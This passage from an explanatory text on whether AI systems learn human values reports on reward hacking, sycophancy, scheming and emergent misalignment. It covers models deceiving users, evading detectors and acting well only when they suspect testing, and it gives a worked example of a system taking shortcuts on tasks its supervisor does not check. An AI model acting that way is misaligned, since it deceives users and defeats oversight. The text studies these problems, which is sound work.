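The second remedy was to have another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of it worked everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognizing. The apple-collecting agent had evaded the tampering detector in much the same way. In both cases, training continued to reward the misbehaviour that the check could not recognize.

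Letting the model reason privately before answering didn't help either. The reasoning almost always rationalized the harmful advice as good for the user and almost never led to better advice.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that no real person gave a rating. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they concede that most people would not give some of the ratings. They reply that the 2 per cent result requires only that a few such users exist, which is hard to dispute. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people judged a model's answers to factual and programming questions, and training on human judgements taught the model to mislead them. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

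A milder version of the problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the update's changes had together weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and users in a small trial had seemed to like it, though some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

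## Language models: knowing what people value and acting on it

A language model trains on ratings like those behind the flattering version of GPT-4o only after it has trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, admire and regret. Unlike AlphaZero or the cooking-game agent, it learns about human values through several channels, and it can represent almost any value that people have put into words. Researchers still dispute whether what it learns about those values determines how it acts.

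### What reaches the model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage from the tokens before it. As with the Atari reward model, the less probability the model gave to the actual next token, the larger the training penalty.

A language model might be trained on a story about a man who finds a wallet full of cash and returns it. The story continues "His mother was", and the next word is "proud". A model that expected "proud" gets a smaller penalty than one that didn't. Nobody has labeled the story as a lesson in honesty, but a model can't predict thousands of such stories well unless it learns which actions make mothers proud.

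Training text reflects the values of people who write, roughly in proportion to how much they publish. It under-represents people whose language has few books and websites, and it shows what people say about right and wrong more often than what they do in private. It includes swindlers' sales pitches as well as mothers' expressions of pride in their children, and the model is trained to predict both. A pretrained model therefore learns what many kinds of people value, but not which of them it should act like.

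Developers supply that indication partly through example replies. People or other language models write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The examples reflect the values of whoever wrote the guidelines for these answers as much as the values of the writers. Like other demonstrations, they don't show the alternatives the writer rejected.

Developers train a reward model on people's ratings, but the model doesn't preserve who disagreed with whom. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. The reward model will score the blunt answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each chose the blunt answer six times in ten. A policy that simply maximizes this reward gives everyone the blunt answer, even when 40 of them firmly dislike it.

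Developers also train models on written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes one way to do this. The model drafts a reply to a harmful request, criticizes the draft using a principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten replies, then have a model compare pairs of replies according to the principles. They train the reward model on these comparisons instead of human judgements about harm, but still use human judgements about helpfulness.

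Principles reflect the values of the people who write them, and they are short. A rule to choose the less harmful reply doesn't define harm, so the model relies on the meaning it learned from earlier training text. Any gap or prejudice in that text can affect how the model applies the rule. Written principles are more practical than the hand-written utility function that Bostrom argued against, but they work only because the model has already learned so much from people's writing.

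### An assistant that watches the screen

None of these channels says much about the particular person using the model. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that learns about one user from whatever appears on her computer. It works in a loop:

1. A vision-language model turns screenshots into text. The system can also take in emails, files and notifications.
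2. An audit step tries to remove anything the user wouldn't expect the system to record.
3. A language model writes propositions about the user and gives each one a confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The system searches for older propositions on the same subject.
5. The language model revises them in light of the new evidence, raising or lowering their confidence.

For example, the system can see a friend's invitation on the screen and conclude with full confidence that the user has a wedding to attend. It can also guess, with a confidence of 0.4, that he needs to buy or rent a suit. An assistant built on these propositions acts on them. After the lead author received such an invitation, the assistant looked, without being asked, for somewhere to rent a suit within his budget.

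The revision step uses a language model's judgement instead of Bayes' rule, so the confidence scores can be odd. In one of the paper's examples, the first proposition is that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and it gets a confidence of 6. He then messages ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, which also gets a 6. The revised proposition, that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, gets a 10. If these were two independent pieces of evidence for a single claim, each enough to move an observer from even odds to a probability of 0.6, together they would justify only about 0.69.

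To test the system, 18 people let it process their last 200 emails and then judged its propositions about them. They rated 76 per cent as accurate, including every proposition with a confidence of 10. Shaikh and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.17, which they consider well calibrated. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for a correct proposition, 0 for a wrong one). Most of the error came from too little confidence. But a system that attached a confidence of 0.76 to everything would have scored about 0.18, so the individual confidence scores improved the result only slightly. Without the search for older propositions, the score was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5.

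Many of the propositions were about values. One person occasionally ordered food for delivery, and the system inferred that they valued convenience and would pay for it. Another participant, reading an accurate proposition, said it felt "kind of weird seeing this in writing". A user's agreement is reasonable evidence that an inference is right, but people can misjudge what they value. Most of the participants were also young, had degrees and were connected to one university.

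The system's mistakes show how much of a person's life is missing from what it observes. One participant said the emails in their account didn't represent their life, and some of the models of participants concentrated on a single hobby or a recent purchase. Another participant had received a phishing email, and the system inferred with fairly high confidence that its contents reflected that person's own interests. A sound model of a person would have to separate what she does on a computer from what other people send or show her. Until it can, anyone able to email her can change what the system infers she wants. Despite the audit, participants also flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions as privacy violations, including some that named their friends.

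In another trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. The accuracy results held up, and two of the five asked to keep the assistant afterwards. The participants knew the research team directly or through an acquaintance, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

Unlike pretraining text, this channel can show that a particular person's values differ from the average. How the assistant uses that information still depends on how its developers designed it. Knowing that a man is anxious about a wedding and has a limited budget would be as useful for selling him an expensive suit as for helping him.

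### How well models predict moral judgements

Models are now very good at predicting what people in general will approve of, at least in familiar situations. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares how closely models and individual people matched the average human rating of social appropriateness across 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings, and several other models did better than nearly all the participants. This is a demanding test of knowledge, but predicting an average favors a model trained on millions of people's opinions over a person with her own opinions. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them would not necessarily expose an error.

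Language models do less well where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models reproduced the spread of human verdicts when most people agreed, but the match worsened as disagreement grew. The models' explanations also drew on a narrower set of values than people's did. A model that always gives the majority's answer can look accurate while leaving out a large minority. If 55 per cent of people condemn an action, "wrong" is the best single prediction, but it leaves out the 45 per cent who don't condemn it.

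Because cultures differ, a model that predicts one population's judgements accurately may not do so for another. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, by Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on dilemmas about whom to save in an accident. It compared their answers with human judgements from an earlier worldwide survey, which had collected about 40 million. How closely a model matched people varied significantly between languages. The dilemmas are artificial, however, and language is an imperfect stand-in for culture, since a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid or Lima.

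Better data could reduce these limits on a model's knowledge. The model would also need a way to apply the right knowledge to each person, because nationality, like ethnicity in the cooking game, may predict little about an individual. Even perfect predictions would not determine how the model uses them.

### Understanding an intention without sharing it

Soares uses contraception to illustrate the difference between knowing what was intended and acting on it. People have learned that natural selection, loosely speaking, "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but learning this did not change what they want or make them find contraceptives abhorrent. He argues that a machine could likewise understand exactly what its makers intended and have no reason to do it, unless they had built it to pursue their intentions.

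"Caring" in this argument doesn't require feelings. A system cares about something, in the sense that matters here, if that thing helps to select its actions. Suppose a system can finish a task by a permitted route that works half the time or by a shortcut that works 90 per cent of the time, and that it chooses whichever has the higher score:

score = P(task gets done) − w × P(the user would object)

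The system estimates an 80 per cent chance that the user would object to the shortcut and no chance that she would object to the permitted route. It then takes the shortcut if 0.9 − 0.8w is more than 0.5, that is, if w is below 0.5. If its estimate rises to 100 per cent, it takes the shortcut only if w is below 0.4. The better estimate therefore changes its choice only when w is between 0.4 and 0.5. If w is zero, the system takes the shortcut however accurately it predicts her objections.

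Soares sketches a design that would connect what a system knows about people's values to how it acts. The builders would identify the part of the system's world model that represents the operator, write rules for extracting her preferences from it, and have those preferences change the ratings that the system gives to outcomes. Even then, the system might remove this connection. For example, a system that gives high ratings to animatronic figures that mimic happiness might predict that further training would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. Its current ratings would then favour removing the part of itself that learns values, if it could.

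Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2013 that programmers can't simply instruct a machine to adopt human values once it is clever enough to understand them, because they must first give the early system criteria for recognizing those values. The programmers don't fully understand the values either, and Bensinger wrote that their imperfect understanding "remains the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions" (quoted in Matthew Barnett, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023). The finished system may understand the programmers' mistake perfectly, but it uses the mistaken criteria to decide whether to correct it.

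This argument applies most strongly to a machine that maximizes a utility function somebody wrote in advance, and language models don't obviously have such a function. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a version that depends less on hand-written goals and more on where a system's abilities come from.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, starts from the fact that an AI able to found a company or invent a new science can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations are practical. Either the system imitates people who already know what to do, or it searches for actions that bring about some result, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do. Such a search finds whatever scores well. It turns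 "it's good if the person is happy" into maximizing the probability that she is happy, for which forcibly drugging her might work best, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

The shortcut example shows how knowing more about the supervisor can then make matters worse. Suppose she checks 30 per cent of tasks and subtracts 1 from the score whenever she catches a shortcut. A system that can't tell which tasks she will check averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 by always taking the shortcut, compared with 0.5 for the permitted route. If it learns to recognize the tasks she checks, it can take the permitted route on those, so that she sees no shortcuts, and take the shortcut on the rest. Its average then rises to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78.

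Byrnes doesn't think intelligence by itself makes a system ruthless, since human beings plan and learn from reward, and most of them aren't ruthless. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, a 2026 interview with Shapira, he said he thinks human kindness and morality ultimately come from the brain's reward function. People want to be nice to their friends because evolution built brains that find this rewarding. He therefore studies which reward functions would produce an agent that people would want to live with. On his account, teaching a planning agent more about friendship wouldn't make it a friend, because it could use that knowledge to manipulate people, as a con artist does.

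### The case that language models changed the problem

Barnett accepts that understanding human values is different from caring about them, and says that MIRI's researchers never expected a very capable AI to lack that understanding. He objects that they described two difficulties, and that language models have made real progress on one of them. A helper can fail to do what you intended because your instructions leave something out, or because she doesn't want to follow them. He thinks MIRI expected both failures to be hard to prevent.

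As evidence, he cites a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The broom pursues its objective, but the objective leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. He also distinguished obtaining the right objective from connecting it properly to the machinery that pursues objectives.

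Barnett's argument concerns the first job, which is to produce an explicit function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system that merely understands human values might not provide one, because it could lie about an outcome or stay silent. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett wrote, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually followed the intention behind a request. He predicted that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

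He defends that standard with another of MIRI's own examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, imagined a man wishing for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a device that grants the wish by throwing her out of it. The wish left out judgements the man would have made himself, such as that his mother should be alive and unburned. Both an ordinary person and GPT-4 could have supplied them.

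Barnett's critics at MIRI replied that he had made progress on the easy part. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that people had assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they meant by value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". This reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, who was talking about an explicit function that developers can use and had already said that GPT-4 need not care about maximizing human value.

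Another reply is that having a good judge available doesn't show how to use one. A few lines of code could make a machine telephone a wise friend and ask her what is good, but that wouldn't solve the problem. A language model is a better component than the friend because developers can consult it at every step, give it the whole history of the task, and build it into the system that acts. But the frozen Atari reward models were also accurate on behaviour that people had seen, and new programs trained to maximise the reward they predicted still found loopholes. A language model's judgement about ordinary outcomes could fail in the same way when a powerful system searches for the outcome the model rates highest.

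Nor does better knowledge necessarily make the right goal more likely to win. Suppose that training favours the simplest goal that fits the data, and halves a goal's initial odds for each extra bit needed to describe it. In a system that knows little about people, describing "do what people value" takes 1,000 bits and describing "do what raters approve of" takes 990. In a system that knows a great deal, the two descriptions can refer to concepts it already has, and they take 30 bits and 20 bits. Both goals are now much easier to specify, but the wrong one is still ahead by 10 bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1. (The numbers are invented. Learning about people might narrow the gap between the goals, close it or widen it, and nobody has measured which.)

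A year later, Barnett regretted the wording of his essay and restated its point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, many AI safety theorists had expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would follow to a literal and disastrous extreme. Language models mostly recognize what the user means and act on that rather than on the literal wording.

He could add that a language model's knowledge and behaviour are harder to separate than the contraception example suggests. After pretraining, the model has no separate objective that its predictions serve. It produces text by sampling from the probabilities it learned for predicting text. If it predicts how a considerate person would answer, and developers run it as that person, it gives the considerate answer. Further training on examples and principles then changes the same network that holds its knowledge of people. On this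 view, training can shape goals and knowledge together, so there is no reason to expect a model to learn what kindness is but end up with an unrelated aim.

Byrnes agrees with part of this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that this is why they are not ruthless by default. He also points out that human brains, unlike language models, do not turn predictions of words directly into speech. Someone who expects a friend to say a word is predicting sounds, but to say it themselves they must control their own larynx.

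Byrnes is pessimistic about what comes next. He asks readers to imagine sealing millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented writing, science and industry without anyone supplying new training data. To do the same, the AIs would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks they would accumulate errors unless they judged ideas by their results. Over the centuries, the influence of those results would replace that of the human writing the AIs started from. He concludes that either language models will stay imitators and something else will overtake them, or developers will make them pursue results so effectively that they become ruthless too.

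Commenters on the essay raised two objections. First, developers already use a growing amount of reinforcement learning on language models, so Byrnes's claim that nearly all of their abilities come from imitation could go out of date. Second, people also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts restrain them. A model that imitated human reasoning well enough might acquire the restraint along with the ambition, and apply both when deciding what to learn. Byrnes answers that models imitate what a person knows at a given moment much better than how she learns and changes over months. Even if he is wrong about what models can do, it would still be unclear whether a model that learned this way would stay restrained.

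Human-like motives would be useful even if they were imperfect. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that the more alien a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case.

### Comparing what models say with what they do

A language model's statements about values may not govern its choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra found that the two often failed to match, by amounts that varied a lot between models and situations. They asked each model how far it agreed with a value in a given setting, then had it choose between actions that expressed the value and actions that went against it. The test used about 14,800 actions, covering 12 cultures and 11 social topics.

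This mismatch is good evidence against using a questionnaire to predict a model's behavior, but weaker evidence about the model's motivation. People who say they value their health often skip exercise, and we don't conclude that they have no values. Both halves of the test were also written answers to questions, with nothing at stake. A mismatch might mean that the model represents a value without acting on it, or that its answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Even if the answers had matched perfectly, the model might have been playing a role consistently.

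Anthropic's study *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations between actual users and Claude, the company's assistant. From 700,000 anonymized conversations, the researchers kept about 308,000 in which the answer called for some judgement. They used a language model to identify 3,307 values that appeared to influence Claude's replies. The most common were practical, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others depended on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in questions about contested events. Claude strongly supported the user's expressed values in 28 per cent of the conversations, reframed them in about 7 per cent, and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

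The resistance shows that Claude did not only mirror its users. The study also covers far more ordinary use than a laboratory test could, and it found some conversations in which Claude expressed values such as dominance, probably because users had got round its safeguards. But it measured only the values visible in the text. A system trained to give honest-looking answers would produce much the same transcripts as one in which honesty plays a deeper role in choosing actions. The theorem about people's unknown planners also applies here, because a conversation is behaviour. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the values, and that model may have more readily recognized the ones it was trained to express.

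Researchers can learn more from experiments that change a model's training, because they can see what affects its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles in their reasoning before acting. The principles prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across a wide set of tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

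Both models had surely already trained on plenty of text about deception, so they were unlikely to be learning for the first time that people object to it. The training changed how much that knowledge affected their actions. This supports Soares, since the knowledge had not been enough, but it also supports the view that developers can use ordinary training to make models act on what they know. The researchers couldn't fully establish why the behaviour improved. After the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving well when they suspected a test, like the system that behaves well on the tasks its supervisor checks.

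Training can also make behaviour worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, this didn't happen, although the code was the same.

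After training on a few thousand pieces of code, GPT-4o probably retained what it had learned about human values and could still predict what people would condemn, but it had become more likely to produce it. The result is evidence that knowledge of values is not enough to secure good behaviour. In the harmless version of the experiment, the code had a different meaning in its human context, and that made the difference. What the model knew about people therefore affected how its behaviour changed, which is evidence against the view that training attaches arbitrary goals to a neutral store of knowledge.

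Much more capable models, which work for longer with less supervision, have since replaced the ones used in these experiments. Suppose a developer tested one of the newer models on long tasks and found that it sometimes went beyond what its users had authorized.

That result would limit Barnett's claim about behaviour without refuting it. Staying within the authorized scope is part of doing what someone intended, but a model that fails to do so on long tasks may still interpret short requests very well. The result would also fit Byrnes's expectation that systems trained to get results will treat restrictions as obstacles. But the model could also fail because it misunderstood where its authority ended, lost track of the restriction, or wrongly inferred that the user would approve. Only some of these explanations involve a gap between knowing what the user wants and being motivated to do it.

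To tell them apart, the developer would need to know whether the model could identify the action as outside its scope when it took it. If it couldn't, better instructions or a better model of the user might help. If it could, explaining the limits more clearly would do little, and the developer would have to change what training rewards.

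## How to test whether a system has learned human values

When a model oversteps its authority, its developer has to find out whether it misunderstood the user or disregarded her, and most tests can't show which happened. The weakest tests check only whether a system predicts choices it hasn't seen. Harder tests check whether it recovers a reward function the tester already knows, applies a learned value in a new setting, or behaves differently when it learns from people with different values.

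### Predicting choices and recovering known rewards

To test prediction, researchers train a system on part of their data and count how often it correctly predicts the remaining, held-out choices. A high score shows that the system has found some regularity in what people do, but how much that means depends on what a trivial program would score. In the cooking game, 84 per cent of the recorded onions ended up in the player's own pot, so a program that always predicts "own pot" is right 84 per cent of the time, even though it can't tell a generous player from a selfish one. Even a perfect score doesn't establish which values people hold, because a sensible planner with the true reward function and a perverse planner with the reversed one make the same choices.

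In a recovery test, the tester picks a reward function, generates behaviour from it, shows the learner only that behaviour, and compares the reward function the learner infers with the original. This is more demanding than testing whether the learner can predict behaviour, because the learner has to identify the value that produced it. But the tester needs to know the true reward function in advance, which usually means simulating people or assigning them a goal.

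Comparing the two functions is also harder than it looks. Suppose a woman's true rewards for three ways to spend an afternoon are in the first row, and two learners return the other rows:

| | Help neighbour | Own work | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner A | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Learner B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A's rewards are the true ones multiplied by 10, plus 30, so a machine that maximized them would do exactly what she wants. B's rewards are much closer to the true numbers, and two match exactly, but a machine that maximized them would turn on the television.

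STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that Skalse and Abate use to analyse errors in inferred rewards, removes such harmless differences before comparing anything. For a single choice, one version works like this:

1. Subtract the average reward of a policy that chooses at random. The true rewards become (1, 0, −1), A's become (10, 0, −10) and B's (0, −1, 1).
2. Divide each row by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. The true rewards and A's both become (0.71, 0, −0.71), and B's become (0, −0.71, 0.71).
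3. Take the distance between the resulting rows and halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

A's distance from the true rewards is 0. B's is 0.87, which is half the square root of (0.71² + 0.71² + 1.41²). The complete reversal of her values, (0, 1, 2), would have a distance of 1.

Tasks with many steps allow another harmless difference. If a robot gets a bonus for entering a room and repays it in full on leaving, the bonus changes the rewards along the way but not which plan is best. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, cancels such bonuses by adjusting the reward for each step from a situation s to a situation s′:

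adjusted reward = reward + g × m(s′) − m(s) − g × M

Here m(s) is the average reward for a step out of s, M is the average over all situations, and g is the discount per step. EPIC then computes the correlation r between the two sets of adjusted rewards, and the distance is √((1 − r) / 2). For B in the table, r is −0.5, so the distance is again 0.87.

EPIC averages over steps that the tester chooses, which can include ones no robot could take, such as jumping from the kitchen to the garden. STARC uses the environment's actual dynamics, which allows guarantees for both small and large distances. If the distance between two reward functions is small, a machine that optimizes one can lose only a little as measured by the other. If the distance is large, the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and using one function to choose between them causes a substantial loss as measured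 by the other.

Often, though, a tester knows what the learned function is for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring how much is lost when the function is used for that purpose. Their approach applies to the example of the woman at the gym's front desk. Joining was worth 8.9 to her under one of the reward functions that fitted her behaviour and −7.1 under the other, and going home was worth 0 under both. So sending her to the gym loses 7.1 if the second function is true, and sending her home loses 8.9 if the first is.

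Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods arbitrarily pick one of the functions that fit the evidence and act as if it were true, without estimating the loss if it is wrong. They would instead minimize the worst-case loss. Here that means sending her to the gym with a probability of about 0.56, which limits the expected loss to about 3.9 whichever function is true. They call this lowest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for a given use. The same evidence is poor for advice but good enough for imitation, because a machine that only had to imitate her could copy her exactly and lose nothing under either function.

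### Tests from infant psychology

If a system applies a value in a new setting, that is better evidence that it has learned the value itself rather than the circumstances in which people showed it. The system that learned altruism in the cooking game passed a test of this kind in rearranged kitchens, with the help of hand-made features. In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward used a much simpler version with infants of five and nine months. She showed them a hand repeatedly reaching for a ball on the left, with a bear on the right, and then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although reaching left was the more familiar movement. They had apparently expected the hand to reach for the ball again.

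In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned this and similar experiments into a test for machines. In each episode, a system watches eight videos of simple shapes moving around a grid, in which one shape, the agent, behaves consistently. It then watches two possible endings and predicts the agent's movements in each. Its largest error in each ending is the measure of surprise. The system passes if this error is larger for the ending that breaks the pattern, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

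The five tasks test whether the system expects an agent

- to prefer an object and not the place where the object usually is;
- to have preferences of its own, which a newcomer need not share;
- to settle for the other object if walls surround its favourite;
- to fetch a key only when a barrier blocks the way;
- to take an efficient path, unless it has wandered inefficiently before.

The training videos cover only simpler situations. For instance, some show an agent crossing the grid to a single object, and others show an agent choosing between two objects right beside it, but none show an agent crossing the grid to the object it prefers. A system has to combine what it learns from both kinds of video.

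Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) used an explicit model of planning in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The model assumes that each agent picks an object as its goal, according to its own probability of choosing each one, and heads for it with some degree of efficiency (b in the noisy-choice model). The program infers these probabilities and the efficiency with Bayes' rule.

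A small calculation shows why this works after only eight videos. If the program starts as if it had already seen each agent choose the red object once and the blue object once, then after eight trips to blue it gives blue a probability of (1 + 8) ÷ (2 + 8) = 0.9 on the next trip, wherever blue is. For a new agent, the probability of choosing blue is 0.5. If walls surround the blue object, the program rules it out and gives red a probability of 1. It needs no training on any of these cases, because the answers follow from its assumptions about what an agent is.

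Neural networks have to learn that structure from the videos. The table shows the percentage of pairs each kind of system judged correctly. The first column covers the three networks Gandhi and colleagues tested. IRENE is a later network from *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023).

| Task | First three networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Explicit planner |
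|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 26–48 | 81 | 49 | 99.7 |
| Separate agents | 48–50 | 49 | 75 | 99.2 |
| Blocked favourite | 74–82 | 86 | 86 | 99.7 |
| Use of the key | 67–80 | 85 | 72 | 98.5 |
| Efficient path | 83–89 | 77 | 95 | 96.0 |

The score of 26 is more informative than a score near 50 would have been, because that network had learned from the agent's eight trips that the agent liked a location. The other two early networks mostly ignored the trips and predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The video transformer got the preferred object right much more often but didn't attach preferences to particular agents. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* reports that the transformer matched infants more closely than earlier networks did and was also prone to exploiting shortcuts. IRENE did better with separate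 agents but scored at chance on the preferred object.

The last column isn't a fair comparison with the others. Tan and colleagues gave their program the rules of the grid, including what keys do, and direct access to where everything was. They also tuned its measure of surprise on artificial episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because of its strong assumptions and because those episodes resembled the test. (Their own network didn't work from raw video either. It received a description of each object's type, position, colour and shape.)

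*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with three-dimensional scenes, gives a cleaner comparison. Its 3,360 trials cover four ideas: preferences, efficient action, hidden obstacles, and the trade-off between reward and effort. The trade-off is the closest to value learning. An agent climbs a medium-sized wall to reach one object but gives up at a very high one. To reach another object, it crosses an easy obstacle but gives up at a medium one. A system that has understood the trade-off should expect the agent to choose the first object when both are available, even though the system has never seen the agent choose between them.

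Shu and colleagues compared a neural network with a planner, giving both the true positions of the objects. The planner simulates the physical scene, tries different rewards and costs for the agent, and keeps those that reproduce the agent's movements. When training covered every type of trial, the network scored 90 per cent and the planner 96, compared with 91 for an individual person. When the researchers tested them on a type of trial left out of training, the network fell to 65 per cent and the planner to 94. On the trade-off trials, the network dropped to 48 per cent, which is chance. In another type of trial, the surprising video shows an agent passing straight through a wall. A network that hadn't trained on such videos ranked only 5 per cent of the pairs correctly, presumably because it had learned that short paths are normal but not that walls are solid.

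So the high score after full training was a poor guide to what the network had learned. The network had picked up cues that stop working when the scene changes, such as which object had the big obstacle in front of it.

The planners' scores also need some discounting, because the benchmarks' designers programmed the shapes to pursue preferred objects efficiently, as the planners assume agents do. Their success shows that a correct model of the agents allows fast learning from little evidence, but not that the model is correct about humans. Shu and colleagues checked that people share these expectations. In a sample of 240 test trials, viewers on average found every surprising video more surprising than its counterpart. This is evidence about how people interpret agents, but it doesn't show how well those expectations describe the people a machine would have to learn from.

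These scores come from fairly small, specialized networks and are at least three years old, so they are weak evidence about today's large models. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines the two methods. A language model generates guesses about what an agent might prefer and estimates how likely each action would be under each guess. The program then infers the agent's preferences from its moves, such as heading towards one restaurant when another is closed. A programmer no longer has to list the possible preferences, but the result depends on the language model's assumptions about how people behave.

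### Replacing the people

The task with separate agents is a small version of a more powerful experiment, in which the tester keeps a system's design fixed and changes the people it learns from. If the system learns values from people, its behavior should change with theirs.

No published study described here runs the whole experiment, but its parts are familiar. It could go as follows:

1. Choose two groups whose values differ on something measurable, such as how much of their own money they give away. Select them by that measure, and not by a trait like ethnicity that predicts it poorly.
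2. Record both groups in the same situations. Train one copy of the system on each group, with identical code, features and training time.
3. Train two further copies on random halves of a single group. The difference between these copies shows how much variation to expect by chance.
4. Put all the copies in a setting that appears in none of the recordings, and put new members of both groups in it as well.
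5. Compare each copy's conduct with the conduct of both groups there.

Suppose the first group gives away 40 per cent of its money in the new setting and the second gives 15 per cent, while the two copies give 36 and 18 per cent respectively. Each copy's giving is close to its group's. If both copies had given 27 per cent, either the evidence didn't affect the part of the system that selects its actions, or the features left out whatever distinguishes the groups. AlphaZero would fail this test completely, because the games it plays don't depend on people's values.

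Without the people in step 4, as in the money game, a tester would see only that the copies differ and might conclude that they had learned generosity. But if the first group gave 15 per cent in the new setting and the second gave 40, the copies would have learned something about the recordings that doesn't generalize the way people's behavior does.

The groups might also behave differently for reasons other than their values. One group might be less skilled, more hurried, or in the habit of turning left. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the groups have the same values but different habits. The copies should then behave alike, at least wherever the habits don't serve the values. A program that only imitates will usually pass the main experiment and fail the control, as will a value learner whose model of humans treats habits as preferences.

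### Certifying a machine with a few questions

Someone buying a household robot wants to know whether it will act acceptably by her values, however its makers trained it, and she can't rerun its training with other people to find out. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare the problem to a driving test and look for the shortest exam that would answer this question for any robot.

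They define alignment by conduct, which avoids the problem of comparing rewards number by number. A robot is aligned to within a tolerance ε if, from every starting situation,

value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy ≤ ε

where the person's reward function determines both values. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

A short exam can then give a guarantee under two assumptions. The robot must be rational, which means that it always takes the action that is best by some reward function of its own. And both reward functions must be weighted sums of the same features. Each question then offers the robot two routes and tests an inequality:

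sum over all features of (robot's weight × (amount on the better route − amount on the worse route)) > 0

In one example, a robot crosses an island. A person gives it 50 points for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to test whether any robot on this island has learned these values. The first asks whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and the second asks whether it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

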